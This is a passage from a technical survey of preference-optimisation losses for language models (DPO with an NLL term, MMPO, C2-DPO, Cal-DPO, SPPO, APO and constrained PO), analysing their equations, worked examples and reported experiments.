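Pang and colleagues ran the same procedure on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
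| DPO with NLL term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with NLL term, final round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On GSM8K, the combined loss did much better than either part alone, and fine-tuning before DPO did not work as well as including the NLL term throughout. On MATH, fine-tuning achieved most of the first-round gain and DPO achieved none of it. On ARC-Challenge, DPO achieved most of the first-round gain without the NLL term.

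The log-probabilities help explain the GSM8K result. Under DPO, preferred solutions became less probable during training. Fine-tuning raised their probability but raised that of the rejected solutions almost as much, presumably because the same model had generated both and they had much in common. The combined loss raised the probability of preferred solutions and lowered that of rejected ones.

Later rounds helped partly because they used fresh solutions. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy only to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%. Gains then shrank, and the fourth round added half a point.

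Pang and colleagues were unsure whether the NLL term would still be necessary if other models had written the responses. The translation experiments suggest that it can help in that case, since many of their preferred responses came from GPT-4 or human translators. The benefit depends on the task. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports modest gains from adding the term to DPO on GSM8K but no consistent gain on summarisation.

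### Maximum marginal likelihood

Najafi and Fyshe (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, start from likelihood instead of adding it to a preference loss. In their method, MMPO, the policy generates a hidden response z, which leads to the desired output with a probability that rises with z's reward. The likelihood of the desired output is called marginal because it is a sum over every possible z.

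Since that sum is too large to compute, MMPO keeps only the two responses in the preference pair. It gives each a score s, equal to its log-probability under the policy plus a reward term, and maximises

log(exp(s_w) + exp(s_l))

The gradient of this objective is

σ(s_w − s_l) ∇log π(y_w|x) + σ(s_l − s_w) ∇log π(y_l|x)

Both weights are positive, so the update pushes both responses up, the higher-scoring one more strongly. If the policy strongly favours the rejected response, that response may receive nearly all of the push. Najafi and Fyshe therefore add a DPO-style loss, −log σ(s_w − s_l), to raise the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

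In their published code, the two parts have equal weight, and most of the expression cancels. Since log σ(s_w − s_l) = s_w − log(exp(s_w) + exp(s_l)), the total loss is

−log(exp(s_w) + exp(s_l)) − log σ(s_w − s_l) = −s_w

The reward term in s_w depends only on fixed settings and the reference policy, so it is constant during training, and only the NLL of the preferred response is left to optimise. The full method is therefore ordinary fine-tuning on preferred responses, and neither β nor the rejected response affects its gradient. This explains one of the paper's main findings, that results hardly change with β.

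The experiments still usefully compare DPO with fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Najafi and Fyshe trained four models on about 73,000 pairs for five epochs. The table gives each method's highest win rate against the starting model, as judged by two other language models, and its average accuracy on ten general tests at that point.

| Model size | MMPO win rate | DPO win rate | MMPO accuracy | DPO accuracy |
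|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 68.1% | 16.3% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| 360 million | 67.5% | 71.8% | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| 1 billion | 67.3% | 51.5% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| 8 billion | 63.4% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 57.4% |

DPO badly damaged the smallest model, whose win rate was 16.3%. Najafi and Fyshe chose their training settings by how often the preferred response scored higher on held-out pairs, a measure that can improve while the model's answers get worse. DPO might therefore have done better with other settings. At 8 billion parameters, DPO was ahead on both measures, although this experiment updated only a small part of the model because of memory limits.

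### Setting the weight

How large α must be depends on how strongly the push against the rejected response also lowers the preferred one. For a single pair, let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let w be the pair's weight in the DPO gradient. Define

c = (g_w · g_l) / ‖g_w‖²

After a small step of gradient descent, the change in the preferred response's log-probability is proportional to w + α − wc. The response therefore gains probability if

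α > w × (c − 1)

When c is below 1, DPO alone is enough. With β = 0.1, w is 0.05 at the start of training, so a pair with c = 1.5 needs an α above 0.025. Other pairs in the batch also affect the result, so this threshold is only a rough guide to the size of α needed.

As the margin grows, w shrinks, and so does the required α. If α stays fixed, the NLL term gradually comes to dominate training. Cho and colleagues warn that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the NLL term pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does from the start.

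That comparison assumes that the NLL is a sum over tokens. Pang and colleagues also used β = 0.1 and α = 1, but they divided the NLL by the response's length. For a 200-token response, this amounts to a weight of 0.005 on the sum, a tenth of DPO's starting weight, so the NLL push would overtake DPO's only at a margin of about 29. A value of α therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the NLL is a sum or an average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives weights of 1.0 for both losses in TRL, a popular training library, and anyone copying them should first check which form of the NLL they apply to.

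Pang and colleagues tried values of α from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. Liu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.2 with a length-averaged NLL in their mathematics and coding experiments. *Reg-DPO* (2025), which trains video-generation models, by default sets the NLL weight equal to the DPO gradient's coefficient, so the preferred example's gradient has twice the weight of the rejected one's. By the inequality above, this is enough whenever c is below 2, and the NLL term cannot dominate as the margin grows.

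To impose a constraint instead of a fixed penalty, a developer can set a minimum for the average log-ratio of preferred responses and adjust α during training to meet it. A minimum of zero would keep preferred responses, on average, at least as probable as under the reference policy.

### The cost of imitation

The NLL term alone is smallest when the policy reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, including their faults. DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected responses, so it can improve a policy that is already better than both.

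Suppose 30% of preferred responses and 60% of rejected ones contain a certain kind of error, while the policy makes it in 10% of its answers. The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO's optimum gives an error rate of about 3% at β = 1, if responses differ only in whether they contain the error. Minimising the NLL alone would raise the rate to 30%. With both terms, the rate depends on α.

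Even expert-written data can have this problem. When Xu and colleagues compared human translations into English with those of their starting model, one automatic scorer rated the model's version higher in 73% of cases and another in 60%. Fine-tuning on the human translations would often have taught the model to produce worse translations. Using the best of three candidates as the preferred response reduced this risk. The human translation was chosen for only 17% to 27% of sentences, depending on the language.

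Checking only the final answer has a similar problem. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so some preferred responses in the ARC-Challenge experiment probably reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The NLL term makes that reasoning more probable too. Accuracy still rose, which suggests that sound solutions had more effect on training than lucky ones.

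The term is therefore most useful when preferred responses are better than what the policy usually produces, as with verified solutions or answers from a stronger model. If only some preferred responses are better, a developer can limit the term to pairs whose preferred response is better than a fresh answer from the policy. Morimura and colleagues use this test to filter data. When the policy's own answers are better, DPO-Positive is less restrictive, because its penalty applies only when the preferred response is less probable than it was under the reference policy.

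## Fixing the probability shared by each pair of responses

The NLL term and DPO-Positive add support only for the preferred response. Constrained Controlled DPO (C2-DPO) instead links the two probabilities in each pair, so that one can rise only if the other falls. Asadi and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, first circulated the method as C-3DPO in February 2025, renamed it in a revision that June, and published the journal version in 2026.

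### A second equation

The preference loss determines only the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 20 in the example with reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. C2-DPO adds a second equation:

φ(π(y_w|x)) + φ(π(y_l|x)) = φ(π_ref(y_w|x)) + φ(π_ref(y_l|x))

Here φ is a strictly monotonic function: it always rises or always falls as its input grows. The right-hand side is constant because the reference policy never changes.

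If a policy meets this condition and has a positive margin, the preferred response must have gained probability and the rejected one must have lost it. To prove this for increasing φ, suppose the rejected response has not lost probability. Its log-ratio is then at least zero, and the positive margin means that the preferred response's log-ratio is higher, so the preferred response has gained probability. One φ term has risen and the other has not fallen, so their total exceeds the reference total, which violates the condition. The rejected response must therefore have lost probability, and the preferred response must have gained it to keep the total equal to the reference total. If φ is decreasing, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed.

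Asadi and colleagues prove this for the policy that minimises the loss with soft labels, where the target margin is positive. The proof uses nothing else about the minimum, so it holds at any point in training where the policy satisfies the equation and the margin is positive. They require only that φ be monotonic, but it must be strictly monotonic, because a constant function is also monotonic and would constrain nothing.

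### Keeping the product or the sum

Asadi and colleagues propose two choices of φ. With φ(p) = log p, the constraint keeps the product of the two probabilities at its reference value, here 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Since the preferred response must be 20 times as probable as the rejected one,

20 × π(y_l|x)² = 0.0002

which gives the rejected response about 0.0032 and the preferred one about 0.063. With φ(p) = p, called the identity constraint, the sum stays at 0.03. Then 21 × π(y_l|x) = 0.03, and the probabilities are about 0.0014 and 0.029.

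| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 and 0 |
| Logarithmic constraint | 0.063 | 0.0032 | 0.934 | 1.15 and −1.15 |
| Identity constraint | 0.029 | 0.0014 | 0.97 | 0.36 and −1.95 |

Under the logarithmic constraint, the preferred response's log-ratio always rises by as much as the rejected one's falls. The pair's total probability can increase, as it does here, leaving less for other responses. The identity constraint keeps the total for all other responses at 0.97, although training may still redistribute it among them.

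The two versions differ more when each pair has a single label and the loss has no finite target. Under an exact logarithmic constraint, the loss would keep falling until the preferred response had a probability of 0.9998 and the rejected one 0.0002. The policy would then have memorised one recorded text. Under the identity constraint, the preferred response can gain at most the reference probability of the rejected one, so its probability could never exceed 0.03. Asadi and colleagues cite this cap as an advantage of the identity version.

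For long responses, the cap can be very tight. In the worked pair from the derivation of DPO, the reference log-probabilities are −42 and −47, so the preferred response has 99.3% of the pair's total probability. Its log-probability can rise by at most 0.007, so nearly all of the margin has to come from lowering the log-probability of the rejected response. If the two values were swapped, the preferred response could gain up to about 5.

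### The losses used in training

Neither equation is easy to impose exactly on a neural network, so Asadi and colleagues add the deviation from it to the DPO loss as a penalty. For the logarithmic version, the loss is

L_DPO + λ × average of [log-ratio(y_w) + log-ratio(y_l)]²

The log-ratios are already available from the DPO loss, so the penalty costs almost nothing to compute. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio, turns the penalty on a pair into

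(λ/β²) × (r̂_w + r̂_l)²

The penalty therefore pushes the sum of the two implicit rewards towards zero. It is zero for rewards of 3 and −3, but large for rewards of −3 and −6, which are a typical sign of likelihood displacement.

The identity version needs the logarithm of a sum of two probabilities, which for long responses may be too small to store. Asadi and colleagues avoid computing the probabilities themselves by using the fact that, for positive a and b,

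log(a + b) = log a − log σ(log a − log b)

This holds because σ(log a − log b) equals a/(a + b). For log-probabilities of −347 and −350, the formula gives −346.95. The penalty is the squared difference between this quantity under the policy and under the reference policy:

λ × [log(π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) − log(π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x))]²

Each version also has a form that uses the absolute value of the deviation instead of its square, making four variants in all. The published pseudo-code swaps the labels of the two forms, so the branches marked as using the absolute value (ℓ1) compute the square, and vice versa.

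The experiments used λ = 0.0002 throughout. The table shows what the squared penalties would add for the pair in the worked example at β = 0.1, first with its original log-probabilities and then after both have fallen by 20.

| Policy log-probabilities | DPO loss | Logarithmic penalty | Identity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 and −50 | 0.474 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| −60 and −70 | 0.474 | 0.336 | 0.065 |

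Both penalties distinguish the two cases, but the logarithmic one is about five times as large after the fall, because it includes the losses of both responses. The identity penalty depends almost entirely on the more probable response.

### Why the penalty carries no guarantee

The proof requires the equation to hold exactly, but a penalty only increases the loss when the equation is violated. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the penalised loss does not necessarily raise the probability of the preferred response or lower that of the rejected one.

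The strength of the penalty, λ, matters because one update to a neural network changes the probabilities of both responses. If a developer could set every probability independently, λ would rarely matter. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two log-ratios, and the logarithmic penalty depends on their sum, so a policy could satisfy both with any positive λ.

The measure c from "Setting the weight", which compares how strongly the two responses' gradients overlap, gives a rough idea of what λ = 0.0002 achieves. Let S be the sum of the log-ratios and w the pair's weight in the DPO gradient. When S is negative, a small step on the squared logarithmic loss raises the preferred response's probability only if

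2λ × |S| × (1 + c) > w × (c − 1)

With c = 1.5 and w = 0.05, the weight at the start of training for β = 0.1, S has to fall below −25 before the penalty reverses the decline. The gradient of the absolute-value form has the same size however large the violation is. For the same pair, this form would not reverse the decline until w had dropped to 0.001, which happens at a margin of about 46. These figures ignore the influence of other pairs, but they indicate that the penalty limits severe displacement and still allows a good deal of mild displacement.

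It also pushes the rejected response up whenever S is negative, which works against the preference loss. A larger λ would hold the sum closer to zero but might slow the growth of the margin. Adjusting λ during training could enforce a limit on the average deviation, but enforcing the equation for each pair would require a separate multiplier for every pair in the dataset. Only the log-ratios of individual pairs show how often the preferred response has risen in probability and the rejected one has fallen.

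### Experiments on three models

In their main experiment, Asadi and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on example responses. They trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback Binarized, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 had scored four responses to each prompt, and the dataset pairs the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random.

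Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 judged whether C2-DPO or DPO gave the more helpful answer to each of 200 held-out prompts. Averaged over ten random seeds, all four variants beat DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best. Asadi and colleagues report the win rates only in charts. They did not tune λ separately for each variant, so the ranking of the variants may partly reflect how well one value suited each of them. The logarithmic variants may also have done best because they penalise a joint fall more heavily.

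They also compared the models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset, again over ten runs. Each run generated new answers from the same trained models, so the variation between runs reflects randomness in generating answers but not in training. With 200 prompts, a single win rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points, and generating more answers to the same prompts removes only part of that error.

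On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversation in eight categories with GPT-4 as the judge, the logarithmic variants scored higher than DPO, DPO-Positive and the related methods Cal-DPO and SPPO. GPT-4 also scored the training responses, so the test favours models that have learned its preferences. This applies to every method in the comparison and does not obviously favour C2-DPO.

The logarithmic version also outperformed DPO when Asadi and colleagues trained OLMo-13B-SFT, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the same data. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for one epoch on the preferred summaries in a dataset of Reddit posts, then trained it further with each method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 compared the resulting summaries with the preferred ones, and C2-DPO had a higher win rate than DPO. The first version of the paper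 limited this claim to higher temperatures, which make sampling more random.

The experiments support the claim that a very small penalty on the sum of the log-ratios can help at these sizes, but they do not establish that C2-DPO is generally better than a well-tuned DPO run. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none outperformed plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are many.

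### A target for each response: Cal-DPO and SPPO

C2-DPO fixes the sum of the two implicit rewards and lets the preference loss determine their difference. Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) fixes both. *Cal-DPO* (2024) argues that a pairwise loss ignores the absolute values of rewards. It therefore calibrates each implicit reward to the scale of the true reward, so that the log-ratio equals r/β.

The true reward is unknown. As Asadi and colleagues describe the method, it uses 1/2 for every preferred response and −1/2 for every rejected one, which gives the loss

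−log σ(margin) + (r̂_w − 1/2)² + (r̂_l + 1/2)²

With β = 0.1, the squared terms are smallest at log-ratios of 5 and −5. The first term, which is the DPO loss without β, is almost flat at the resulting margin of 10, so it barely moves the optimum from those values.

SPPO (self-play preference optimisation), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a very similar loss. Asadi and colleagues describe it as Cal-DPO without the DPO term. The two squares that remain can be rearranged as

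½ × (r̂_w − r̂_l − 1)² + ½ × (r̂_w + r̂_l)²

The first part is a squared loss on the margin, like IPO's but with a target twice as large. The second is the penalty from the logarithmic version of C2-DPO. The weight on the sum is ½ in SPPO and λ/β² in C2-DPO. With λ = 0.0002 and β = 0.1, the C2-DPO weight is 0.02, so SPPO penalises a nonzero sum 25 times as heavily.

The table compares the targets for a pair with one label at β = 0.1.

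| Method | Sum of log-ratios | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | not controlled | 5 |
| C2-DPO, logarithmic | 0 | no finite target |
| Cal-DPO | 0 | just over 10 |
| SPPO | 0 | 10 |

Fixed targets stop the margin from growing without limit, whereas C2-DPO's penalty does not. However, fixed targets treat a near-tie and a clear win alike unless the data contain several labels per pair. For example, if 8 of 10 labels favour one response, the SPPO targets shrink to log-ratios of 3 and −3.

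A target can also be impossible to reach. A log-ratio of 5 means the response becomes 148 times as probable, which cannot happen if its reference probability is above 0.7%. Full-length responses have probabilities far below that limit, but one-word answers often exceed it.

### A direction for each response: anchored preference optimisation

Anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses from 2024, specifies which way each probability should move without setting a value for it. One version minimises

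−σ(r̂_w) + σ(r̂_l)

This raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one. Each push is strongest when the response is at its reference probability and fades as it moves away. Another version is for policies that already write better answers than the preferred responses in the data:

σ(r̂_w) − σ(r̂_w − r̂_l)

It lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected response's more, which widens the margin. Choosing between the two versions means judging how good the data is relative to the policy. That choice is implicit in C2-DPO, Cal-DPO and SPPO, which are all built on the assumption that the preferred response's probability will rise.

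### When a pair-level constraint is the wrong choice

A second equation makes the solution unique but doesn't show which solution is right, because the correct probabilities depend on how good the other possible responses are. In the running example, the best policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 when the other responses are weak and 0.004 when they are strong. The logarithmic constraint gives 0.063 in both cases, which would be correct if the other responses had a Bradley-Terry strength of about 3, compared with 10 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one. The identity constraint gives 0.029, which would be correct if the other responses had a strength of 7.

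Both constraints thus treat the typical alternative as better than the rejected response and worse than the preferred one. This is reasonable when a strong model wrote the preferred responses and a weak one wrote the rejected ones, but wrong when the policy already writes better answers than either, because both probabilities should then fall. Similarly, Asadi and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that raising the preferred response's probability did not always produce the best model, and that the best results usually came when some responses outside the data gained probability.

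Good results also do not require the implicit rewards to sum to zero. *ACPO* (2026) tests a method with asymmetric constraints on models that handle images and text. Its implicit rewards settled near 10 for preferred responses and −20 for rejected ones, compared with about 2 and −25 under DPO. The preferred responses kept much more of their gain, and the margin grew slightly, from 27 to 30. A zero-sum penalty would have discouraged this outcome too, since the rewards sum to −10.

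Rankings create a more basic conflict. If a developer turns a ranking of three responses into three pairs, an exact logarithmic constraint requires the log-ratios in each pair to sum to zero. This is possible only if all three log-ratios are zero, so the policy could learn nothing about these responses. The same holds for any strictly monotonic φ. A soft penalty still allows learning but hinders it. This problem did not arise in the main experiments because UltraFeedback Binarized has one pair per prompt. For ranked data, a developer could keep only the best and worst responses.

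The logarithmic constraint also works poorly for short answers. In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, the preferred token, "Sure", started with a probability of 0.98. Its log-probability could rise by only 0.02, so an exact constraint would limit the margin to 0.04. This would prevent the displacement they observed, but only because the model could learn almost nothing from the pair.

Developers can also limit displacement without tying the two responses together, by deriving the loss from a different divergence. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) does this with a loss called SquaredPO. After one epoch of DPO on Reddit summaries, the probability of many preferred responses had dropped a great deal. The drops were consistently smaller with SquaredPO, and the difference widened as training continued. The same pattern appeared in a 0.5-billion-parameter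 Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback for four epochs.

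## Requiring the preferred response to be the more probable one

C2-DPO and related methods measure every change from the reference policy, so a pair can have a positive margin even when the policy gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed constrained preference optimisation (Constrained PO) in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. The method aims to make the preferred response the more probable one. Its soft version encourages this order, and its hard version requires it. Constrained PO shares the abbreviation CPO with Contrastive PO, the 2024 translation method, but the two have little else in common.

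### A lower loss with the wrong order

The condition is on δ, the policy's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The margin is δ − δ_ref, where δ_ref is the same gap under the reference policy.

Suppose δ_ref is −3, so the reference policy is 20 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one. If training raises the gap to −1, the margin is 2. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, but the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable as the preferred one.

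RLHF can end in the same place. If Δr is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the formula for the best policy gives

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β

With Δr = 0.2, the best gap is −3 + 2 = −1. This reward difference means that only 55% of judges prefer the preferred response, which is too slight a preference to justify the divergence needed to reverse the order. At β = 0.1, the order would reverse if more than about 57% of judges favoured the preferred response.

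Yang and colleagues call the policies with δ_ref < δ < 0 the "undesirable solution space". They argue that DPO can become trapped there because a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as its margin grows. The size of this drop by the time δ reaches zero depends on β and δ_ref. At β = 0.1 and δ_ref = −3, the weight falls only from 0.050 to 0.043. With the same β and δ_ref = −47, it falls to 0.0009, which would make further progress very slow.

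Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this effect premature satisfaction. In their example, with β = 1, the weight falls to 24% of its starting value as the gap rises from −3 to −1. With β = 0.1 it would fall only to 90%, so the example overstates the problem for the β values most developers use.

In the example with Δr = 0.2, the RLHF optimum lies in the undesirable space, so finding a policy there does not prove that training has failed.

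### Testing the conditional equivalence

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if δ_ref > −Δr/β for every pair, which means that the best policy under RLHF must give the preferred response in each pair the higher probability. In their appendix, they accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the gap, but maintain that the two objectives agree only under this condition.

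The condition is not needed when each pair has many labels, split in the same proportions as judges' true preferences. DPO's optimal margin is then Δr/β, so its optimal gap is δ_ref + Δr/β, as in RLHF. If 55% of judges prefer the first response, δ_ref is −3 and β is 0.1, both methods end with a gap of about −1, so the preferred response is still the less probable one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proved in 2024 that the two methods share this optimum, whether the gap is positive or negative.

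With one label per pair, RLHF and DPO differ because DPO has no finite optimum. They differ just as much when the reference policy already favours the preferred response. For example, if δ_ref is 3, RLHF stops at a gap of 5 and DPO continues past it.

Yang and colleagues make different assumptions about the labels in the two halves of their proof. To show that the methods agree when the condition holds, they assume that labels occur in the proportions the Bradley-Terry model predicts. To show that the methods disagree when it fails, they count only the loss on the recorded label, which falls when the gap is raised slightly above the RLHF optimum. The table applies this second argument to both cases, with β = 0.1 and Δr = 0.2.

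| Reference gap | Change in the policy's gap | Loss with one label | Average loss with many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (condition fails) | −1 → 1 | 0.598 → 0.513 | 0.688 → 0.693 |
| 3 (condition holds) | 5 → 7 | 0.598 → 0.513 | 0.688 → 0.693 |

The losses are the same in both rows, so the divergence between DPO and RLHF comes from the number of labels, not the reference gap.

Constrained PO is better understood as changing DPO's objective than as repairing its derivation. Yang and colleagues themselves describe the RLHF result as the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence, even when it makes the rejected response more probable. The case for their method depends on whether a policy should make the preferred response more probable even when that trade-off would not.

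### How often the order is wrong

Yang and colleagues tested their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset of pairs that a reward model had labelled, and found that 45.5% of pairs violated it at β = 0.1. The reward term Δr/β averaged 0.20, while the reference gap had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the sign of the reference gap determined whether almost every pair met the condition.

The reward term looks too small. Its average of 0.20 at β = 0.1 implies a reward difference of 0.02. At that difference, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that judges would favour the preferred response 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably not on the scale that model assumes. If the true average difference were 2, judges would favour the preferred response 88% of the time and the reward term would be 20. The violation rate would then be about 30%, assuming reference gaps are normally distributed.

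Negative reference gaps are common. Yuan and colleagues found them in about 45% of pairs in UltraFeedback, even when the reference policy had already had preference training.

After training, many policies still make the rejected response more probable than the preferred one for a large share of pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response is at least as probable as the rejected one, and reports values below 60% for a range of models trained with DPO or RLHF. Zephyr-7B-DPO reached 42% on a dataset with known preference proportions, where exact optimisation would have given between 90% and 100%, depending on β.

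A negative gap is often weak evidence about quality, however, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, an extra 94 tokens lower the total by 47, about one standard deviation of the reference gap. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raises Zephyr's ranking accuracy from 42% to 54%. Requiring a positive raw gap therefore forces the largest changes where a good answer is much longer than a poor one.

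Dividing by length removes most of this bias, but a model does not generate text from length-normalised probabilities. According to the ranking study, ranking accuracy is also not a reliable measure of quality. Accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy stayed near the reference policy, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was too far from it.

The order of the two responses matters most when a prompt has only a few possible answers. If the choice is between "yes" and "no", a model that always picks the most probable token will give the preferred answer only if that answer is the more probable one. With two particular 300-word essays, the policy is unlikely to reproduce either, so knowing which is more probable is much less useful for predicting what users will see.

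A positive gap also does not prevent likelihood displacement, because both responses can lose probability while the gap stays the same.

### The soft version

The soft version adds the average gap to the RLHF objective:

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ × average δ

The coefficient γ sets how strongly the objective favours preferred responses. For a prompt with one pair, setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero gives

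r(x, y_w) − β × log-ratio(y_w) − β + γ/π(y_w|x) = λ

r(x, y_l) − β × log-ratio(y_l) − β − γ/π(y_l|x) = λ

Here λ is the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. The terms in γ contain inverse probabilities because the derivative of log π is 1/π. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes λ and leaves

β × (δ − δ_ref) = Δr + γ × [1/π(y_w|x) + 1/π(y_l|x)]

Solving for Δr and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model would give a loss, but the inverse probabilities belong to the unknown best policy. Yang and colleagues replace them with those of the reference policy, which a developer can compute before training:

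loss = −average of log σ(β × margin − γ × [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)])

This loss differs from DPO's only in subtracting an offset from β × margin, so the two are identical when γ = 0. With many labels per pair, the offset raises the optimal margin by offset/β. With one label, there is still no finite optimum, but the pair's gradient weight stays high for longer.

Yang and colleagues assume that the objective has a unique maximum, which is a more basic problem than the approximation. For any positive γ, the objective has no maximum, because the gap grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, while the KL divergence stays finite. The equations describe a point where the gradient is zero, which is not a best policy.

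Their bound on the approximation error does not cover the experiments either. One of its conditions limits γ to β/(2e) times a factor of at most 1. At β = 0.1, the value they used to count violations, γ could be at most 0.018, but the experiments used 0.25.

### Inverse probabilities of long responses

If both answers are one word long and the reference policy gives the preferred one a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.7, the inverse probabilities add up to about 6.4. Multiplying by γ = 0.25 gives an offset of about 1.6.

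Longer responses make the offset enormous. The worked pair from the derivation of DPO has reference log-probabilities of −42 and −47, so the inverse probabilities are e⁴² and e⁴⁷, and with γ = 0.25 the offset is about 6.5 × 10¹⁹. β × margin is negligible by comparison, so the pair's weight stays at β however large the margin becomes. The update then raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other with constant weight, much like the unweighted method that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. When a log-probability is below about −89, the inverse probability is too large to store in 32-bit arithmetic.

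The published algorithm uses the raw formula, and the paper specifies no length normalisation, cap or calculation in logarithms. An appendix describes the extra computation for each pair as "two scalar divisions and one addition".

The experiments probably did not use raw probabilities. If they had, nearly every pair would have had a weight of β at any γ between 0.1 and 0.4, so changing γ within that range would hardly have affected training, yet the reported scores changed considerably. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens before inverting them would give offsets of a sensible size, as would using a constant. The paper describes a simplified version with a constant offset of 2γ′ and calls it the most practical form. But it defines γ′ through the average of the same inverse probabilities, so a developer would have to set γ′ by hand to keep it small. Anyone reproducing the results would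 do well to check first how the published code computes this term.

The method's guarantee also depends on the size of the offset. Yang and colleagues prove that the soft version's optimum makes the preferred response more probable in every pair if γ is large enough for the worst pair in the dataset. At β = 0.1, a constant offset of 0.5 raises the optimal gap by 5, which is small compared with the gap's standard deviation of 47. Under the normal approximation, this would lower the violation rate only from 45.5% to about 41%.

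### The hard version

The hard version, which Yang and colleagues call E-CPOC, starts from a constraint on the RLHF objective:

maximise expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to δ ≥ γ for every pair

Here γ is the smallest gap allowed between the two log-probabilities, not a weight. This problem is better behaved than the soft one because its constraint can be written as π(y_w|x) ≥ e^γ × π(y_l|x), which is linear in the probabilities. There is therefore a single best policy whenever the constraints can all be satisfied at once.

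For a prompt with one pair, the solution follows from a Lagrange multiplier μ.

1. If the unconstrained gap, δ_ref + Δr/β, is already at least γ, the constraint changes nothing.
2. If it is smaller, the best policy sits at the limit, so δ = γ.
3. In both cases, therefore, δ* = max(γ, δ_ref + Δr/β).

The multiplier again appears in the equations alongside inverse probabilities, as μ × [1/π(y_w|x) + 1/π(y_l|x)]. This time the product is known to equal β times the shortfall that the constraint has to make up, so the inverse probabilities never need to be computed.

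In the running example, the constraint with γ = 1 raises the gap from −1 to 1. If the pair has only a tiny share of the total probability, the exact solution raises the preferred response's log-probability by 0.54 and lowers the rejected one's by 1.46, relative to the unconstrained solution.

Training needs a loss that does not depend on the unknown Δr. Yang and colleagues assume the worst case, Δr = 0, and define the shortfall from the reference gap alone. They also smooth the corner of the maximum:

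Φ = (1/τ) × log(1 + exp(τ × (γ − δ_ref)))

loss = −average of log σ(β × margin − β × Φ)

When the smoothness parameter τ is large, Φ is close to max(0, γ − δ_ref), so the expression inside σ is close to β × [δ − max(γ, δ_ref)]. The preferred response gains probability in the exact solution, but the loss cannot ensure this because it still depends only on the gap.

Assuming Δr = 0 also makes the method overshoot. With many labels, its optimal gap is max(γ, δ_ref) + Δr/β, which is 3 in the example, whereas the constraint requires only 1. Yang and colleagues describe the two problems as equivalent, but they prove only that the loss leads to a gap at least as large as the constrained optimum.

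The error bound for real training is too loose to guarantee that the constraint holds. With 60,000 pairs, β = 0.1 and a loss within 0.001 of its minimum, the bound allows an error of 219 in the gap of an individual pair, even in the most favourable case. The analysis also assumes that the estimated preference for each pair becomes more accurate as the dataset grows, which is not true if the new data consist of new pairs with one label each.

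Noisy labels also cause problems. If a dataset contains the same pair with opposite labels, the constraints require both δ ≥ γ and δ ≤ −γ, which no policy can satisfy. If a pair's only label is wrong, the constraint forces the wrong order. A developer would need to replace repeated labels with the majority label and apply the constraint only to clear preferences.

### Margin ranking

Search engines often rank results using models trained with a hinge loss, max(0, m − (s_w − s_l)), where s_w and s_l are the scores of the better and worse items and m is a target margin. The loss is zero once the better item leads by m. Yang and colleagues show that the DPO loss divided by β approaches this hinge loss as β grows, with log-probabilities as the scores and δ_ref as the target margin. In the example the target is −3, so a policy could reach zero loss while giving the rejected response a higher probability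 than the preferred one.

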